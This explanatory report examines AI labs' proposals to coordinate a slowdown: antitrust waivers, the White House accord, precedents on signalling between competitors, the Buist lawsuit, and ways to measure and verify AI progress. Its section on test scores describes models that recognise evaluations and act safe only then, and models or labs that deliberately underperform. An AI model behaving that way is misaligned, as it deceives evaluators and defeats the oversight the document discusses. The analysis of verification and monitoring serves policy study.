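In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would first accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its systems and staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. He warned that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

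He asked for an antitrust waiver, a government assurance or exemption that protects a specific form of cooperation between competitors from antitrust liability. According to Constantin, he wanted a narrow one that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves becoming a legal problem. Governments would not have to take part.

A waiver like that would allow the labs to coordinate but would not enforce their agreement. The labs would be in roughly the position of the Chicago railways in the 1880s, which could meet openly but could punish a cheat only with price wars. Openness would still help, because the labs could write down exact terms and hire auditors without creating evidence for a prosecutor. They might also be able to sign contracts that a court would enforce, if the waiver covered such contracts.

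### The legal routes

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) goes through four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing after a failed test.

| Version | What a lab commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though it may face public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
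| Pausing agreement | A contract with other labs to test, notify and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with a shared auditor that tells it when to pause | In between, because one lab's failed test still stops the others |
| Legal requirement | Whatever the law demands | None |

The labs' reasons for pausing might not help them in court. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently, because most of the people at risk from AI are not its customers. But he doubts that a lab's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

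Federal agencies could reduce that doubt by issuing guidance. The Justice Department can review a specific proposal in advance and say whether it would object, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give advisory opinions. The two agencies also opened a public inquiry in 2026 into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work. But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

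Congress could protect the labs more fully. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests building on two existing laws. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research instead of condemning it automatically, and they can't award triple damages. The Act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for pauses tied to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. A 2015 cybersecurity law already exempts companies that share information about threats from antitrust law, and a similar exemption could cover sharing safety research. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

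A third route is to let the industry write its own rules under government supervision. Lawfare describes how this works for American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, an industry body that writes and enforces conduct rules. It spends about $1.3 billion a year, raised from industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry. The 1933 codes also gave private rules the force of law, but the code authorities were made up mostly of the firms they policed.

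American courts look for that kind of supervision when a state claims that its rules shield firms from federal antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to shield a North Carolina dental board that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The board was run mainly by practising dentists, and no state official had actively supervised its decision.

### The case for and against a waiver

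Felstead's main argument for acting is that uncertainty alone deters cooperation, even when a court would eventually allow it. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour, but only models they had already released. He suggests they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators, though he offers no direct evidence. He also points to a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Keeping that promise could itself amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output.

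He does not want a general exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them did not want one either. The most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine safety work but that agency guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limited competition. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber chose whom to ask, so they are at best a rough guide to expert opinion. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

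Other critics doubt the labs' motives. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies want immunity from collusion law along with their own special regulator and a ban on state AI laws.

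FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar point days after Amodei's essay. He said that a company seeking both regulation and an exemption is asking for barriers that protect it from new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His remarks were still a bad sign for the labs. Felstead had some hope that the FTC would write new guidelines on collaboration, because Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old ones in 2024. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* presents the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, not the narrow one Amodei had described.

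Amodei responded to the accusation of self-interest in August, before he asked for the waiver. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies.

The history gives the critics a good deal of support. Large firms strongly influenced the 1933 codes, and the Irish levy would have discouraged any remaining processor from growing. Even permission just to talk is a bigger concession than it sounds, because chat alone raised prices sharply in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. Labs allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily start discussing what to charge for it. A waiver would be safer if it covered only named topics and officials attended the meetings, but then governments would have to take part after all.

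### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Trump published the text, one page plus signatures, on his Truth Social.

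Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
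3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

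As an agreement between competitors, the accord is weaker than the 1933 codes. It doesn't limit how fast anyone advances, and no Chinese developer signed it. The auditors report to each company's own directors, not to the other signatories. The NRA could at least take away a firm's Blue Eagle. Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026) had made a related objection to Amodei's plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

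The accord doesn't settle the antitrust question either. The companies may feel safer meeting to discuss standards because the president asked them to, but after the *Socony-Vacuum* ruling they could not count on his approval as a defence.

By November Amodei had gone beyond asking for permission and outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. If Congress passed such limits, labs would not need a waiver to obey them, and the government could punish a lab that broke them, so the other labs would not have to retaliate.

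## Public announcements as coordination: airline fares and AI safety frameworks

Without a waiver, AI labs take a legal risk if they negotiate a slowdown in private. But a chief executive can publish an essay that every rival will read. Companies in other industries have used public statements to propose terms to competitors, to accept them, and to warn what would happen if a competitor refused.

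In July 2004, Valassis, which printed the coupon booklets that come with American newspapers, was in a price war with its only competitor, News America. Valassis's chief executive told stock analysts on a call that the company would stop bidding aggressively for News America's customers and would quote them a floor price well above the going rate, but that the price war would resume if News America kept pursuing Valassis's own customers. The Federal Trade Commission called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006 without admitting that it had broken the law.

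The FTC didn't have to show that News America accepted, because the FTC Act also covers unfair conduct by a single company. Customers can't sue under that statute, so they have to use Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements.

### How a court decides that rivals agreed

Companies can form an illegal agreement without meeting. In 1934 the general manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top. He wanted them to stop supplying their best films to cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or showed double features. Most of the distributors went along in several cities, and there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. But in *Interstate Circuit* (1939) the Supreme Court found an agreement, because each distributor knew the others had received the same invitation and would have risked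 losing business by accepting it alone.

In 1954 the US Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Several distributors had refused to supply new films to a suburban cinema near Baltimore, but each had its own commercial reasons.

*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) explains why judges are cautious. A few large firms that know they will keep competing with one another may match prices without agreeing to anything. This is called tacit coordination, and it is usually legal. Judges therefore look for "plus factors", meaning conduct that makes little sense unless a firm is acting with its rivals.

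Kovacic and colleagues criticize courts for listing these factors without saying how much each one proves, and propose ranking them with probability theory. Suppose a judge initially puts the chance that some firms colluded at 20%, then learns that they did something 60% of colluding firms would do but only 10% of independent firms would. The judge's estimate should rise to 60%. If 90% of both groups would have done it, the estimate should stay at 20%, which is why similar prices prove little.

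Public announcements can count as a plus factor. In 1990 the federal appeals court for the western states let a case against several oil companies go to trial partly because they had announced price changes publicly. The announcements seemed to have little use except to inform competitors.

### Fares that nobody could buy yet

American airlines had a much better system for exchanging messages than press releases or analyst calls. They jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which collected their fares and sent them at least once a day to travel agents' computers and to the airlines. Each fare could carry a first ticket date and a last ticket date, which set the first and last days it could be sold. Airlines could also attach footnotes with their own codes.

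An airline could propose an increase without charging it to anyone if it filed the higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks away. The table shows a simplified exchange of the kind the government described. Lakes, based in Chicago, and Gulf, based in Houston, are invented airlines that both normally charge $209 to Denver.

| Day | Filing | What the rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Gulf sells Chicago–Denver tickets for $159 | Gulf wants Lakes's customers |
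| Tuesday | Lakes files $159 fares on both Chicago–Denver and Houston–Denver, with the same footnote code and a last ticket date of the 20th | Lakes will end both discounts if Gulf ends its own |
| Wednesday | Gulf adds a last ticket date of the 20th to its discount | Gulf accepts |
| Thursday | Lakes files a $229 fare on both routes, on sale from the 1st of next month | Lakes proposes an increase |
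| Friday | Gulf files $219 on both routes from the same date | Gulf makes a counteroffer |
| Monday | Lakes changes its $229 fares to $219 | Lakes accepts |

No passenger has paid $219 or $229 at this point. If Lakes had just started charging $229, it would have lost customers to Gulf until Gulf decided whether to follow. The discount from Houston to Denver also punishes Gulf more cheaply than a general price war would, in a way that OPEC's members never found. Lakes sells few tickets on that route, so the low fare costs it little, but the route matters to Gulf.

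On 21 December 1992 the Justice Department sued ATP and eight airlines, which its *Competitive Impact Statement* lists as Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA, United and USAir. One count alleged that the airlines had used the system to fix fares. The other alleged that the way they ran the system made coordination too easy.

The airlines argued that advance notice let travellers buy before a fare went up. That was true in principle, but airlines often postponed or withdrew the increases they had filed, so travellers couldn't rely on the dates. Few travellers saw the footnote codes either.

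### The settlement and what happened to fares

United and USAir settled when the Department of Justice sued. The other six airlines and ATP accepted a second decree in March 1994, which the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1994) explains. Under the decrees, the airlines could no longer file fares that weren't yet on sale. They could use last ticket dates only for promotions that they also advertised to the public, and they couldn't use codes or footnotes to send messages or to link fares on different routes. They paid no fines and admitted no wrongdoing.

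The airlines could still raise fares whenever they liked and see one another's current fares, but they could no longer propose an increase at no cost. An airline that wanted a higher fare now had to charge it and hope the others followed.

In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Amalia Miller (2010) compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have held back from colluding while the government was watching. They also found a partial substitute for first ticket dates. They raised fares at a weekend, when few people booked, and withdrew the increase by Monday if nobody had matched it. If this substitute explains Miller's result, banning one channel did little lasting good because a handful of firms that saw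 one another's prices every day could easily find another.

### Container rates in Europe

The European Commission investigated a similar practice among container shipping lines. Several times a year, a line would announce a "general rate increase" on its website or in the trade press, usually three to five weeks before it took effect. An announcement might give an increase of several hundred dollars per container from Asia to northern Europe, but not the total price. The announcements weren't binding, and the lines sometimes changed or postponed an increase.

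The Commission worried that customers could do little with such figures, while competitors could use them to test one another's intentions before anyone risked losing business. In July 2016, fourteen lines, including Maersk and MSC, agreed to three-year commitments, without any finding that they had broken the law. They would announce prices no more than 31 days before those prices took effect, and would include at least the main charges. An announced price would be a binding maximum, although a line could still charge less.

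The EU's highest court had been more lenient in 1993, when it overturned most of a decision against wood pulp producers that announced their prices every quarter. Paper makers had asked for early notice because pulp was a large part of their costs. A useful test for applying these cases to other industries is whether an announcement would still be worth making if competitors couldn't read it.

### What the labs' safety frameworks tell rivals

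Rivals can read a lab's safety framework as easily as the public can. The table compares three frameworks by the date of the version described.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
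| Promised safeguards | Some protections whatever rivals do, plus regular public reports on risk | Safeguards before releasing a "high" risk model, and during development at "critical" | Stronger security and release controls at each "critical capability level" |
| Link to rivals' conduct | Promises to match rivals' safety efforts, and to delay if it leads and the risk of catastrophe is significant | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Wrote in February 2025 that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

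OpenAI's framework comes closest to a published limit on the speed of AI progress. One sign that a model has reached the critical level for self-improvement is that it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and keeps up that rate for several months. OpenAI pledges to pause at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A suspicious reader could see the last row of the table as a set of signals. OpenAI's clause resembles the trigger strategies in repeated games, since OpenAI offers restraint as long as others show it and warns that it may relax if they don't. Lowering its own safeguards would punish a rival only indirectly, by taking away whatever advantage the rival had gained by skipping them. The sugar refiners did much the same when they copied a member's violation.

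Anthropic's policy goes further in proposing terms, listing stronger measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt but doesn't promise to adopt alone. Before February 2026, it had promised not to train models beyond certain capability levels unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' safety efforts works like a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, which can discourage price cuts because a competitor gains little from making one. Here the effect would be more welcome, because a rival that added a costly safeguard would know that Anthropic had promised to keep up and would have less reason to fear falling behind.

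The three labs also wrote clauses about rivals within about six months of one another: Anthropic in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. Copying is enough to explain this apparent parallel conduct, because each lab publishes its framework and the others read it.

The innocent reading is more convincing overall, because governments have asked for these documents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and explain any important changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies signed, also calls for a framework. A lab would therefore have good reason to write one even if its competitors could never read it.

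No law requires the clauses about rivals, but the public has an interest in knowing that a lab might relax its safeguards under competitive pressure. A lab that did so without having disclosed the possibility could be accused of deception. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

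The clauses are also too vague to help labs coordinate much. The head of Valassis named his competitor and gave a floor price, but OpenAI doesn't define "comparable safeguards" precisely enough for a rival to know when its own safeguards fall short. In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, vague promises did little to sway the players who received them.

### Four days in September 2026

The labs' leaders were more direct in September. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the 12th, days after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Amodei wrote that companies must slow their improvement of AI models, though not halt training. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, and called on governments to make those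 companies do the same.

Musk agreed within hours. His whole reply, as quoted by Constantin, was "Dario is right." Altman also agreed on the need to pace the frontier, which he said had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added "we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, AP reports.

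On the 14th, Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

These statements differ a lot in how much they committed anyone to. Musk's reply committed his company to nothing. Altman made a specific promise to let evaluators in, but that doesn't by itself slow the development of any model. Nobody named a rate of progress, a date or a penalty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions a more concrete form of restraint, but it delayed a share sale rather than a product: OpenAI was holding off on going public that year while it continued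 its safety efforts.

Lehane's statement probably matters most, because if the companies had been talking for weeks, the public exchange may have reflected a private one. They could discuss how to test models for dangerous behaviour with fairly little legal risk, but not how quickly to improve them. Lehane's statement alone doesn't show which they discussed.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On Friday 18 September, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the newer name for Musk's xAI) and Google in federal court in northern California. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

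The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of Section 1, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and an injunction.

The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. Stan notes that it contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, the other leaders' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's statement as the confirmation. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

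The point about the waiver is weaker than it looks, since a company may ask for permission because it hasn't yet acted. OpenAI's decision not to wait helps the plaintiffs more, although Altman may have meant safety work that needed no exemption.

*Interstate Circuit* is a better precedent for plaintiffs, since it shows that rivals can accept an open invitation through their conduct. Amodei's essay also provides a possible plus factor. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose that advantage. He also described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and a plaintiff could present those evaluators as the cartel's monitoring system.

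The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to give facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. The complaint in that case failed because it described little more than parallel conduct. Anthropic can point out that Amodei called its commitment unilateral and described its later steps the same way in November. The film distributors changed their contract terms after receiving the letter. The plaintiffs will likewise need to show that at least some of the labs did something differently after 12 September, besides admitting evaluators.

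A second defence protects much of what the leaders said. Under a doctrine from Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaching antitrust rules, even if that law would restrict competition. Amodei's calls for a waiver and for government requirements are lobbying of this kind. His appeal to other companies to coordinate is less clearly lobbying, and private talks between the labs might not count as lobbying at all.

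Subscribers may also struggle to prove that they lost anything. A customer of the lysine cartel could compare the price it paid with an estimate of the competitive price, but a Claude subscriber would have to estimate how good Claude would have been if the essay and the replies had never appeared. The request for an injunction avoids part of this problem because it requires subscribers to show a threat of harm rather than calculate past losses.

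If the court found an agreement, the labs would ask it to weigh the safety benefits. The plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even told reporters that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies controlled its safety. He objects to the companies deciding this among themselves, and the engineers' case of 1978 supports that objection.

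Some of the companies may try to keep the case from a jury. OpenAI's terms have required most American consumers to settle disputes through individual arbitration. In a separate suit by ChatGPT users over cloud computing, a California judge refused to send the claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Microsoft's position differs enough from OpenAI's that the ruling is a poor guide to what will happen to OpenAI.

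As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on whether *Buist* could go ahead. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand the labs' internal messages and records of the talks that Lehane described. Those would be far better evidence of whether the companies had discussed how fast to develop AI than anything in the complaint.

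## Is AI progress harder to measure than tonnes or prices?

None of the lab leaders who backed a slowdown in September 2026 said how fast would be too fast. To set a limit, they would need something to count, as the lysine producers counted tonnes. Five questions help to compare possible measures. Is there an agreed unit? Does breaking the limit leave a trace outside the firm? How soon does the trace appear? Can the firm manipulate the figure? Does the figure reflect what the agreement is meant to limit?

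Tonnes do well on most of these criteria. A tonne of lysine is much the same whoever makes it, customers and shippers see it leave the factory, and the cartel could learn of an extra sale within weeks. But producers could manipulate the figures, as Cheil did when it hid about 8% of its European sales. Prices were harder to observe, because only the customer saw a secret discount.

The table applies the same questions to AI. Its answers are judgments, based on the evidence below.

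| Measure | Agreed unit? | Trace outside the firm? | How soon? | Can the firm manipulate it? | Captures what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes sold | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Somewhat | Yes |
| Prices | Yes, apart from rebates | Only through customers | Weeks or months | Yes, with secret discounts | Yes |
| Chips and power | Mostly | Yes, at large sites | Often before training starts | Hard at large sites | Only what a lab could train |
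| Training compute | Yes | Little | During the run, with access | Yes, by splitting up runs | Less each year |
| Test scores | Several rival scales | Only if outsiders can test | Days or weeks, with access | Yes | Partly |
| Released models | Yes, the release date | Yes | The same day | The lab chooses what to release | Only what the public can use |
| Unreleased models | No | Almost none | Possibly never | Yes | Yes, if anyone can test them |
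| Speed of AI research | No | Almost none | Many months | Yes | Yes |

A limit on large stocks of chips could be about as easy to check as a sales quota, and a promise about releases might be easier still. But a pacing agreement is mainly about capability and research speed, which are much harder to measure than tonnes.

### Chips, power and training runs

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a lab runs 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of full speed, the training run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The site would draw roughly 100 megawatts, so the power company, the builders and the chip supplier would all know about it.

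*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could start counting chips right away. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. The paper favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and work on one model can be split among several small sites.

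Counting chips shows how much a lab could train but not what it trained, because the lab also uses those chips to run models for customers. To make a limit on training compute verifiable, a data centre's operator could keep a ledger of what its chips did. Inspectors would verify the entries, perhaps by rerunning some of the work, and check that the chip-hours not accounted for were too few for a forbidden training run.

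Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million are enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or a twentieth of the limit. A lab could complete a forbidden run by using these unaccounted hours every month for 20 months, or by using them at 20 such sites for one month. Cheil hid a larger share of its European sales than the 5% of chip-hours that inspectors miss in this example.

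Rerunning work would also require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Why a compute limit wears out

Better training methods have much the same effect as more chips. A simple way to express this is:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

Suppose training efficiency triples every year and labs agree to cap each training run at 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, a run at the cap produces a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ operations with the old methods, as if a tonne of lysine fed three times as many pigs each year as the year before. To hold capability steady, the labs would have to cut the cap by two thirds each year. They would also have to agree on how much their methods had improved, which each lab keeps secret.

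Labs could instead limit the research that produces better methods, but that research is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could review the code for large training runs and look for unfamiliar methods. A lab that discovered something in secret might then be unable to use it in its main data centres without revealing it.

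### What a test score can prove

Labs usually want their models to score well, but under a pacing agreement that capped scores, they would want low ones. This is a problem for evaluators, because tests can show that a model is able to do a task but not that it is unable to. A model may score badly because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because the lab trained it to fail. Scher writes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. A cartel's invoices have the same weakness, because they can't rule out unreported sales.

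Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes a test less useful if they behave differently elsewhere. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes their test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 3%. Now suppose an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and then behaves like a safe one. It passes 78% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 17%.

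The same applies to capability if a model scores badly on purpose. Scher therefore thinks a test result can give inspectors a reason to investigate but can't settle whether a lab has broken a rule.

Tests also become less useful once the best models can solve nearly every problem, because a much better model then gets almost the same score. In a November 2026 paper for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

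Outsiders can at least run their own tests on a released model. A lab can use an unreleased model for months, including to help build the next one, without any outsider knowing. A limit on releases could even encourage labs to keep their best models to themselves.

### What inspectors could use now

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement assume governments would do the checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance mostly on its own.

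| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data moving between chips and compare it with what the lab declared | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work explains the total computing | Needs development |
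| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other purposes |

The verification layers that could start now depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a group of loyal accomplices. Baker and colleagues think labs could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes the small experiments that Scher worries about. Even perfect verification that a lab had followed a rule would not show that the rule made anyone safer.

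Some monitoring hardware may be available fairly soon. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. They also liked the simpler idea of limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer questions, because text takes up little space, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange far more data.

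Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms that could support restrictions on research. Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated tools, such as an AI system that reads a lab's code and reports only possible violations. Inspectors would still need proof that the tool had checked all the code and nobody had tricked it.

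Labs acting without a government couldn't issue search warrants or run sting operations. They could keep records for an auditor, let an automated system review their code, or have employees from several divisions sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. The statements would take little effort, but Scher thinks they wouldn't stop a competent cheat.

The methods that rely on people may also become less useful as AI does more of the research. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, which is few enough to monitor. If AI systems could do that work, a secret project would need chips but hardly any researchers who might reveal it.

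### How much has Anthropic sped up?

Most details about AI progress and its risks come from the companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the autumn of 2026, however, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for about 11 weeks. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

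METR measured how quickly new models' scores rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

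METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its rivals move faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence wouldn't have settled the matter.

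The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fitted a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

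Another blogger suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's may have doubled a year later for the same reason, and not because AI was helping with the research. The speed-up would then be real, but rivals could infer much less from it about whether it will continue.

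Suppose labs had agreed not to let AI more than double the pace of their research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic added in the private version that the speedup had plausibly exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. With estimates this uncertain, rivals could have argued indefinitely about whether Anthropic had broken the limit, much as the lysine producers argued about Sewon's quota.

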